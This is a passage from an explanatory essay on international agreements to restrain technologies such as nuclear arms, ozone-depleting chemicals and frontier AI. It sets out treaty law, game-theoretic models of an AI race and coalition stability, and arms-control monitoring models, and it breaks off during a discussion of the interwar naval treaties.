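# International Agreements to Restrain Transformative Technologies

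## What is being asked, and what would count as success

An international agreement to restrain a technology is a promise among governments, sometimes joined by companies or scientists, to limit how they develop, produce, sell or use it. They may promise never to do these things, or to do them more slowly or on a smaller scale than they could. Governments have sought such agreements on nuclear weapons, missiles, industrial chemicals and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). These agreements are harder to make when the technology is advancing fast and earning a great deal of money, because the parties have less time to settle the terms and give up more by holding back.

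Attempts to restrain technologies by international agreement have had widely varying results. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires states to phase out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It has 198 parties, practically every state, and the UN Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* puts the phase-out at 99 per cent. In November 2026 the 128 parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons could not agree even to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers under a consensus rule, which lets any party block a decision. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI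 weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

A quarrel over one verb looks petty until one counts the steps between talking and being under an obligation.

### How a treaty comes to bind, and how a state leaves it

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. Governments sign a treaty after negotiators settle its text, but the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that signing usually obliges a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state takes on the treaty's duties by ratifying it, a formal act that normally follows approval at home and the passing of any necessary laws. There is generally no deadline for ratification. A state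 that never signed can often accede instead, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

Even then the treaty must enter into force, and its drafters choose the trigger. A 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, needs 44 particular states, listed by name. OECD-NEA's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* counts 178 ratifications, nearly three times what the criminal court required, but the treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratifications from nine of the 44, including the United States, Russia, China and India. This kind of trigger protects each state from binding itself while a rival stays free, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto.

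Leaving a treaty is easier than joining one. A party to the test ban could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests", according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty* (2026). Where a treaty has no exit clause, a state must give at least twelve months' notice and show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. If a state wants to leave, a treaty therefore cannot hold it for long. The notice period makes the departure public and gives the other parties some months to prepare.

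### Enforcement without a higher authority

Enforcement is what happens to a party that breaks an agreement. Inside a state, the consequences are fairly clear. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had genetically edited, violating ministry regulations, and China sentenced him to three years in prison.

No such authority stands above China or any other state. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention makes every treaty in force binding and requires the parties to perform it in good faith, but the injured parties mostly have to enforce it themselves. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, notes that a state may lawfully suspend or abandon a treaty when another party has materially violated it, and that international law puts conditions on this right so that one breach does not set off a cycle of them. The remedy is awkward because a state that valued the restraint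 also harms itself by giving it up as a punishment.

The International Whaling Commission set catch limits, which the Soviet Union violated. The conference paper *Cheaters Sometimes Prosper* reports that other whalers produced irrefutable evidence of the violations, but member states generally did nothing because they feared that the Soviet Union would leave and others would follow. The violations ended only in 1972, when the Soviets accepted mutual inspection with Japan. The evidence comes from only one fleet, but it suggests that proof of cheating is of little use when governments are afraid to act on it.

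Much of the theory therefore looks for self-enforcing agreements, which each party prefers to join and keep, given what the others will do, without being compelled. The temptations to defect and to free ride work against such agreements. Defection is breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Free riding is benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any, which a state can do legally by never joining. Verification, the means by which parties check on one another, helps against secret defection but not against free riding.

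### Treaties and their substitutes

Governments often choose something weaker or narrower than a treaty. In an export-control club, the states that make a sensitive product agree on which goods need an export licence, and each applies the list through its own law. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, gives two examples from the nuclear field: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, set up in 1974, and the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987. Such clubs mainly limit what outsiders can buy. Members can keep building the products themselves, which makes a club easier to set up than a ban but gives outsiders a grievance.

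A voluntary commitment carries no legal duty. The UN's treaty lawyers distinguish a treaty by its parties' intention to bind themselves under international law, "as opposed to mere political commitments". Voluntary promises are quick to make and can hold surprisingly well in a small community with shared norms, as when biologists paused experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) in the 1970s. A government can enforce national law through courts and prisons, but only within its own borders, and it can repeal that law without other countries' consent. Most treaties on technology still depend on national law, because companies and laboratories do the work that governments have promised to limit.

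### Five tests of success

People who call an agreement a success may mean any of five things:

1. Agreement: the parties settle on a text.
2. Participation: the states that matter join.
3. Compliance: the members behave as the text requires.
4. Durability: the agreement lasts.
5. Effectiveness: the outcome differs from what would have happened without the agreement.

An agreement can pass some of these tests and fail others. The nuclear test ban passed on agreement in 1996 but fails on participation. Even so, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a warning from the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, that a return to testing would erode restraint, which implies that some restraint exists. The whaling commission lasted for decades, but *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen, 1993) rates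 its effectiveness as low from 1949 to the mid-1960s, higher until the late 1970s and lower again afterwards. The paper measures effectiveness against the commission's stated goals, the scientific advice it received and the situation before.

The most important distinction is between compliance and effectiveness. In a hypothetical case, ten states sign a treaty that limits each of them to building 1,000 of a new kind of engine a year. Each had already planned to build only 800, because it could not sell more. Inspectors visit every factory and confirm that each state built 800. Compliance is perfect, but the treaty has changed nothing, because each state would have built 800 without it.

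If the limit is lowered to 200 and every state builds 400 engines instead of its previous 800, all ten are in breach, yet output has halved. *How compliance understates effectiveness* makes the general point that compliance and effectiveness are separate scales, so all four combinations of high and low can occur. A treaty's effect also depends on who participates. If all ten states obey the limit of 200, they build 6,000 fewer engines in total, but an eleventh state outside the treaty could build 6,000 more for the same customers, leaving the world with as many engines as before.

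In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states mostly keep their treaties, but argued that compliance is often high because states write terms that require little more than they would have done anyway. A selection effect also distorts the compliance rate, because states mostly join treaties they already meant to keep.

Judging a treaty's effectiveness means estimating what would have happened without it, and the estimate depends on the assumptions behind it. UNEP credits the ozone treaty with avoiding 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century, but this is relative to a scenario UNEP itself calls extreme, in which the chemicals grow by 3 to 3.5 per cent every year without control. A treaty can also get credit for restraint that had other causes. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists dozens of technologies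 that states delayed or dropped, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Treaty commitments explain a few of these cases, but cost, doubts about feasibility and bureaucratic infighting explain many others. An agreement signed at the time could easily have been credited with those decisions too.

### Whose interests conflict

The leading states have the most to give up. In AI, some strategists think that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, could dominate the world. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race exposes the leader to three dangers: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the machines. How much a leader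 loses by restraint therefore depends on how secure its lead is, and leaders can misjudge that. Some American policymakers expected to keep a nuclear monopoly indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon in 1949.

A ceiling at today's level would keep trailing states behind the leader. A trailing state that expects to catch up will therefore resist it, while one that expects to fall further behind should strongly favor it, since it will never get better terms.

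The position of states without the technology depends largely on whether they expect to be its targets or its customers. Most governments have more reason to fear autonomous weapons than to plan on selling them, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument on such weapons or are open to negotiating one. Developing countries, by contrast, argued that they deserved access to refrigerants for their own growth. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* reports that, in return for taking part, they received ten extra years to meet each obligation, during which they could increase their use of the chemicals.

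Producers lose sales when a technology is restrained, but some may still be willing to accept the restraint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that even well-meaning developers feel competitive pressure to neglect risks that fall on others. A company under that pressure would fall behind if it slowed down alone, so it might welcome a rule that slowed its competitors equally. Users lose a product, which they mind less when a substitute exists. In *The Closing Window*, which argues that governments should keep the option of halting AI development, Barnett (2026) rates society's dependence on AI as harder to reverse than the influence of AI companies.

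Scientists have both called for restraint and been subject to it. Biologists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, and their pause ended in guidelines that let the research go ahead. An AI agreement could intrude more on researchers. Barnett considers tracking them and interviewing them regularly about their work. The public benefits from a technology's products but is also exposed to its accidents. Many of the benefits of restraint come late and go to people who cannot lobby for it. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency expects the ozone treaty to prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer in the United States, including among people born as late as 2100.

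### Four features for comparing technologies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run such models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, by Barnett's figures, while a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model.

Commercial value is the money that parties would forgo by restraining a technology, and it also determines who takes part in negotiations. Military uses dominated the debate over governing nuclear technology, as Vermeer observes, whereas peaceful commercial uses have so far driven AI, which gives private companies a stake they never had in warheads.

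Speed of change matters because negotiators write a treaty's limits for the technology of the time. The most recent amendment to the ozone treaty, adopted in 2016, entered into force at the start of 2019. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that better methods cut the compute needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Over two years that compounds to a factor of 9 to 3,600, so a limit on training compute could be far too loose before a similar amendment took effect.

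A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or harmful uses, so banning the harmful uses tends to block the beneficial ones too. Whether a technology counts as dual-use can change over time. Vermeer classes nuclear technology, the internet and encryption as dual-use but not genetic engineering, and adds that the classification of genetic engineering describes biotechnology policy in the 1970s and that the threat has changed since.

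How easily a technology can be hidden depends largely on whether it needs large physical things that outsiders can find and count. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, whereas encryption is mostly mathematics and software, and American export controls failed to stop its spread. AI resembles both. Rendall and colleagues write that AI, unlike planes or missiles, escapes easy counting. That is true of what a model can do, but a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Some of those chips may be at military sites, where inspectors would face the transparency–security trade-off, because a check good enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. Trained models are much harder to track than chips. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make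 it up, can copy them, and those of the leading openly released systems take up about one terabyte. Barnett doubts that a government which deleted every copy of a dangerous model could prove to other governments that it had done so.

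## Game theory: when restraint pays each side

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In game theory, a self-enforcing agreement is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by being the only one to change its choice. In the simplest case, two states each decide whether to hold back a technology or race ahead with it. The payoffs in the table are invented and represent how much each government values each outcome, with state A's listed first.

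| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by restraining. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is A's dominant strategy, and B faces the same payoffs. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. A signed promise does not help by itself, because each state would still gain by breaking it.

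### Repeated play

Governments usually deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats now risks losing later gains from restraint. Suppose both states restrain themselves until one races, and the other responds after n rounds by racing forever. The cheat collects 5 in each of those n rounds and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 throughout. The comparison depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a government gives a payoff one round from now relative to the same payoff today. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth (5 − 4δⁿ)/(1 − δ), so cheating brings no gain as long as δⁿ is at least 0.5. This requires a δ of at least 0.5 if the response comes after one round, about 0.71 after two rounds and 0.93 after ten, so when detection is slow, restraint holds only if governments are very patient.

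The threat of retaliation also works only when the contest has no known end. If both states know which round is the last, nothing deters them in that round, so nothing deters them in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) may have an end, though at an unknown date. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a contest that ends when one state reaches AGI, which may happen in any round. While AGI seems far off, the threat of retaliation can keep both states restrained if they earn more in the meantime from steady development than from a sprint. Once AGI seems near, the threat no longer deters them, and only the prize and the danger affect their choice.

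### A danger both states share

Now suppose that racing risks a catastrophe that would hit both states. Let K be the expected harm to each, meaning the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would do, and suppose that each state bears K if either or both race.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −K, 5 − K |
| A races | 5 − K, −K | 1 − K, 1 − K |

If K is 1, racing alone still yields 4 and the prisoner's dilemma remains. Once K exceeds 2, racing alone yields less than 3, so a state that expects its rival to show restraint will do the same. But a state that expects its rival to race will bear K whatever it does, and it gets 1 more by racing too. Joint racing therefore stays stable however large K becomes. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together and who each settle for a hare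 if they doubt the other.

A state does better to restrain if it puts the probability that its rival will restrain above 1/(K − 1). This threshold is 67 per cent at a K of 2.5, 50 per cent at 3 and 10 per cent at 11. A state must therefore be nearly certain that its rival will restrain if the danger is just large enough to make restraint stable, but can be much less confident if the danger is much larger.

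Abraham and colleagues derive the same dividing line for AGI. A state that accelerates alone gains the increase in its chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place. If acceleration raises that chance from 50 to 75 per cent and the difference is 8, the gain is 2. The states face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is below 2 and a game of trust if it is above 2. The report's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but its mathematics allows both.

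These results assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer raised the expected loss by more than 1, a state would gain from restraint even when its rival raced, and joint racing would no longer be stable.

### Treaties among many countries

With many countries, free riding becomes a problem even if every member keeps its word. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models a treaty in three steps: countries decide whether to join, members jointly choose what to do, and each outsider then chooses for itself.

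Suppose 100 countries share a harm, such as pollution. Each can abate, meaning cut its part of the harm, at a cost of 1 unit. Every country, including the one that abates, gains 0.3 units for each country that abates. No country abates alone, because it would spend 1 unit to gain 0.3. If all 100 abate, each gains 30 units at a cost of 1, which leaves it 29 units better off.

Members of a three-country treaty would not abate, because each would pay 1 to receive 0.9. With four members, each receives 1.2 and keeps 0.2 after costs. None of them gains by leaving, because the other three would then stop abating and the leaver's net benefit would fall to zero. A fifth country has no reason to join, because it already gets 1.2 without abating and would keep only 0.5 after costs as a member. The stable treaty therefore has four members, the smallest whole number above 1 ÷ 0.3, and produces a total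 net benefit of 116 out of a possible 2,900.

A threat to abandon all abatement if a single country stays out is not credible because, as Barrett points out, governments can always meet again and renegotiate. To punish one holdout, the other 99 countries would each have to give up a net benefit of 28.7. They would soon agree to overlook the offence, as the whaling commission's members overlooked Soviet cheating.

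The model implies that a treaty can hold everyone only when there is little to gain. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can all cooperate, but each gives up 149 to gain 150. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states keep treaties shallow to avoid the burden of enforcement. Barrett replies that free riding may be the greater obstacle. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a punishment that stops members from leaving will also stop them from cheating.

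The countries in this model are identical, unlike real ones, and the result depends heavily on how many there are. With exactly two countries, full cooperation is always stable. A treaty with only four members might cover most of the activity in AI, though not in climate, because few states could train a frontier AI model today.

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that fear of catastrophe can sustain a large treaty, but only if countries know exactly where the danger begins. Suppose that ten countries must together abate 100 units to avoid disaster, that each unit costs 1, and that disaster would cost each country 50. A country that skips one of its ten units saves 1 and loses 50, so it does its share. Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150. Skipping a unit raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point,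 which costs the country only 0.5 in expectation. The country therefore skips the unit, even though the expected loss to all ten is 5. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be does not undermine cooperation in this way.

AI resembles the unfavourable case because nobody knows at what level of capability humans would lose control. But the small number of competitors helps, because a state that does half of the frontier work lowers the probability of disaster by far more than one percentage point when it slows down.

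### How trade restrictions can tip the rest

Trade restrictions give outsiders a separate reason to join. If treaty members in the example of 100 countries stop trading certain goods with outsiders, each broken trade link lowers both countries' payoffs by 0.05. Members of a small treaty lose nearly all their partners in those goods, but once the treaty is large, outsiders lose more than members do.

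With 56 members, an outsider gets 14.00 and would get 13.95 by joining, so it stays out. With 57 members, it gets 14.25 outside and would get 14.30 by joining, so it joins, and the next country has a stronger reason to follow. Membership then tips to 100, where the restrictions impose no loss on any country. Below the tipping point, members do better by leaving. The treaty can avoid this problem with a clause that delays entry into force until, say, 60 countries have ratified.

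The threat is also believable, because each of the 99 members would lose 0.05 by shutting out a single holdout but 28.7 by abandoning the treaty. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders from the ozone treaty. But if each broken link meant a loss of only 0.005, a country would do better to stay out even with 99 members inside. Outsiders may also retaliate with restrictions of their own, which hurts a small coalition most.

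Ordinary trade also affects how many countries join a treaty. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds world markets for fuel and a consumer good to a model in which at most three countries sign. With these markets, stable treaties may have significantly more members, but the paper notes that this would be good news only if they also cut emissions more.

For AI, the tipping point could be low because countries outside the agreement would need advanced chips from the few countries that make them. This helps little if one of those chip-making countries refuses to join.

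### Roussel's four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) applies the two-state game to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. It argues that a moratorium can serve each state's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and this is a reason to check how much the conclusion depends on the paper's assumptions.

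The model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1;
- technological uncertainty, which determines how reliably a lead turns into victory.

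Each state either races or pauses. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both states if a racing state wins, and none if a pausing state wins. A state that pauses can still come first, so "pausing" is closer to slow and careful development than to a ban. When the two states are equals and uncertainty is at the paper's lower level, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

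The combinations fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race because each fears the rival's victory more than the catastrophe. In Trust, as in the stag hunt, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Safe Harmony, the danger is so large that both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas put the boundaries at these values of C, with Trust lying between them:

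| Assumptions | Preemption below | Safe Harmony above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

States therefore move towards restraint when they see the catastrophe as worse, when losing the race would harm them less, or when they are less sure that a sprint would bring victory. A large capability lead makes the frontrunner more willing to slow down and the laggard less willing. Suppose that the winner takes all, uncertainty is low and the frontrunner's lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. Subversion then occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, and both sides pause when C is higher.

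The 15 per cent risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Median forecasts of extinction itself are often near 5 per cent. Lowering the risk to 5 per cent raises the first boundary in the table's top row from 1.6 to 2.9. The boundary would rise to 6.8 if racers still gained as much speed, but the model assumes that a racer who gives up less safety also gains less speed, which may not be true of real research.

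C also depends on how a government sees defeat. When the winner takes all, the loser gets zero, so C measures how much worse catastrophe is than living under the rival's supremacy. For leaders who see little difference between the two, C is close to zero, and they would race. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, polls and the AI summits since 2023 as signs that the perceived cost is rising, but they accept that competition still dominates. Open letters are also weak evidence of what a defence ministry would give up.

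### Is racing still the better choice?

The opposing view is that a state should race whatever its rival does. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is an objection to unilateral restraint, which also loses in the two-state games above unless the danger is very large.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the commentator Hunter Ash raise a broader objection, and the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because a state that fell months behind might never catch up. Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas people who fear superintelligence see building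 it as equivalent to firing it. A state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

The essay gives a short calculation. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of doom and q the chance that the winner loses control. If each side gets zero when nobody builds, building alone is worse than joint restraint when q exceeds W/(W + D). Ash's 50 per cent follows if doom is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula does not include the harm of losing the race.

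But the worse losing would be, the more a state needs to trust its rival before holding back. Suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 per cent chance. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the rival must be at least 62 per cent likely to hold back. Aschenbrenner and Ash are therefore wrong to treat racing as dominant at every plausible level of risk, but right that fear of a secret rival makes restraint harder to reach. One reader of the essay suggested another difficulty, which is that a leader who expects to die of old age could value a quick victory very highly because superintelligence might end ageing.

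The value of winning also depends on whether victory is decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first state to build AGI could dominate the world. Each step in capability may bring only a modest military gain, so dominance may require a lead of many steps. Rivals can also steal the leader's model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Rapid self-improvement by AI might create a large lead anyway, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems. The paper treats none of these arguments as conclusive, since better algorithms and better security could both protect a lead.

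They represent the racing view with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. They then lower joint racing to 1 to account for the dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that victory is decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant: it ties with restraint if the rival restrains and does better if the rival races. The case for restraint requires racing alone to be worth less than 3, which it would be if the table also counted the risk of catastrophe from racing alone. Dung also co-wrote the paper by Roussel and colleagues, so the two works are not independent.

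Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. They wrote in 2025 that states were not yet truly racing, and that racing could provoke the rival it was meant to beat. This matters in a game of trust, because a government that convinces itself its rival will race will choose to race too, and so lose the better outcome of mutual restraint.

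Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states put survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, which turns it into a problem of trust. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

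In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, rather than choosing once, while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

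The outcome depends on the disaster rate, which measures how quickly risk cuts into the value of racing. Suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, that its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and that safety advances at half the top speed of development. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, racing is stable but permanent restraint is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are stable. Above 1, constant racing is not stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. The danger comes from the most capable model, which the leader controls. In the two-state game with cost K, a state that showed restraint alone gained no safety, so joint racing remained stable at every value of K.

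Faster safety research, more patient firms and a higher risk all favour restraint in this model. Secrecy works against it, because a firm that hides its internal models can build a lead before its rival responds. Starting late also makes restraint harder. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Racing is therefore the dominant strategy in these models when the shared danger is small compared with the gain from racing while the other side holds back. That gain is large when victory is decisive and racing reliably achieves it. If the danger is larger, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, unless the leader would be safer slowing down even if the other side did not.

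### What the payoffs leave out

All these results follow from payoffs the modellers chose. Nobody has measured how much worse any government considers a catastrophe than a rival's victory, yet this determines whether two equal states race (C = 1) or might trust each other (C = 3). Where two outcomes are stable, the mathematics does not predict which one governments will reach.

Most of the models also assume that both sides share the same view of the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among their simplifications, and it is a serious one. Suppose two governments both put K at 4 in the game above, but each believes the other puts it at 1. Each expects the other to race, so both race, although each would have kept an agreement.

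A deeper problem is that no state acts as a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration seeks re-election every four years, which can reward choices that harm the country later. Abraham and colleagues describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers with different incentives. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their future profits in a disaster, while a government also has to consider the harm to its citizens. A president might therefore prefer restraint at a level of risk that the country's leading AI company or defence ministry would accept to stay ahead.

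## Models of monitoring: what must be seen, and how soon

Slow detection weakens the threat of retaliation in a repeated game. A government that wants to prove its restraint can shorten the delay by letting foreign inspectors into its factories, and if they see enough, it can hardly hide a violation. Yet states seldom agree to limit their arms, even though military spending took about 2.2 per cent of world output in 2016. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors who check a base for forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it.

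### A deal without inspectors

In this model, states A and B divide something they both want, worth 1 unit in each period. B can try to arm in secret. A can respond by attacking B or by arming too, and both responses count as a costly conflict. In each period, A proposes a division, and B accepts or rejects it and then decides whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, both states see that B has become stronger, and A has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may or may not notice the attempt.

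Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the reward ends and both states behave as they would have without a deal. Such a deal can hold without inspectors if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

where

- δ is the discount factor, as in the repeated game;
- λ is the probability that one period's investment in arms succeeds;
- τ is the probability that A detects an investment by its own means, such as spies and satellites;
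- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict;
- k is what one period's investment costs B;
- W is what B can expect in total once it has the new arms;
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends.

The right-hand side is B's temptation, the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is the reward B puts at risk. A can offer B at most the whole surplus, because beyond that A would do better without a deal. B loses the reward if it succeeds in arming, which has probability λ, or if it fails and A notices, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

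Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1 and k is 0.2. The thing in dispute is then worth 20 units over all periods. Suppose also that conflict would leave A with 15 and B with 1 and destroy the other 4, so that S is 4 and V is 1. If new arms would raise B's expected payoff to 13, then W − V is 12 and the temptation is 0.94. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.38 + 3.42τ, so A must detect at least 16 per cent of attempts. If new arms would raise B's expected payoff to 19, W − V is 18 and A must detect at least 33 per cent. A government that can detect 20 per cent by its own means could therefore accept a deal in the first case but not in the second.

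The faster a state can arm and the more it would gain from arming, the more closely its rival has to watch. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter less when both sides already have many. An AI agreement would need especially close monitoring if a few months of secret work could bring a decisive advantage.

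### What inspectors give away

Inspectors raise τ. If they learned nothing except whether B was arming, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would discover any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than without the deal, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime. In this model, then, mistrust alone does not explain arms races.

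But inspectors usually learn other things too. Suppose that in the harder case, where W is 19, inspectors would detect 60 per cent of attempts. If what they learn raises A's value of conflict from 15 to 16 and lowers B's from 1 to 0.5, the surplus shrinks to 3.5 and the required detection rate rises to about 41 per cent, so the deal still holds. If A's value of conflict rises to 18, the deal fails even with perfect detection. A would then want at least 18 of the 20 units to keep the peace, leaving B at most 2, but B could expect about 2.6 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

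A deal must therefore reveal enough to deter B from cheating but not so much that A would rather exploit what it has learned. How hard this is depends on what inspectors have to visit and what other secrets are kept there. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into weapons. This may explain why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

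The model leaves out false alarms. These would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that had complied might still be punished. The model also treats inspections as free, on the grounds that they cost little compared with arms or war. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and get a similar result, in which a severe trade-off on either side rules out a deal.

The assumption that B's success becomes public at once fits AI less well. It is plausible for a state that wants its new weapons to impress a rival, but a state with a powerful AI model might prefer to keep it secret and use it for research or for breaking into computers. Cheating would then be more tempting than the formula implies.

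### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but American intelligence could not confirm the suspension on its own. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

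Convincing inspections would have had to cover the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. The United States was meanwhile helping Saddam's opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. A government hiding weapons would have obstructed the same visits, so captured recordings are better evidence that Iraq was protecting the regime. In them, senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger it. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

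The case supports the claim that Iraq feared inspectors for reasons other than its weapons. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. That conclusion is harder to accept, because Iraq intended to rearm and the United States had other reasons to want Saddam gone.

The interwar years allow a neater comparison, because the same governments limited one kind of arms and failed to limit others. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. Small excesses in tonnage could escape notice, but they mattered little.

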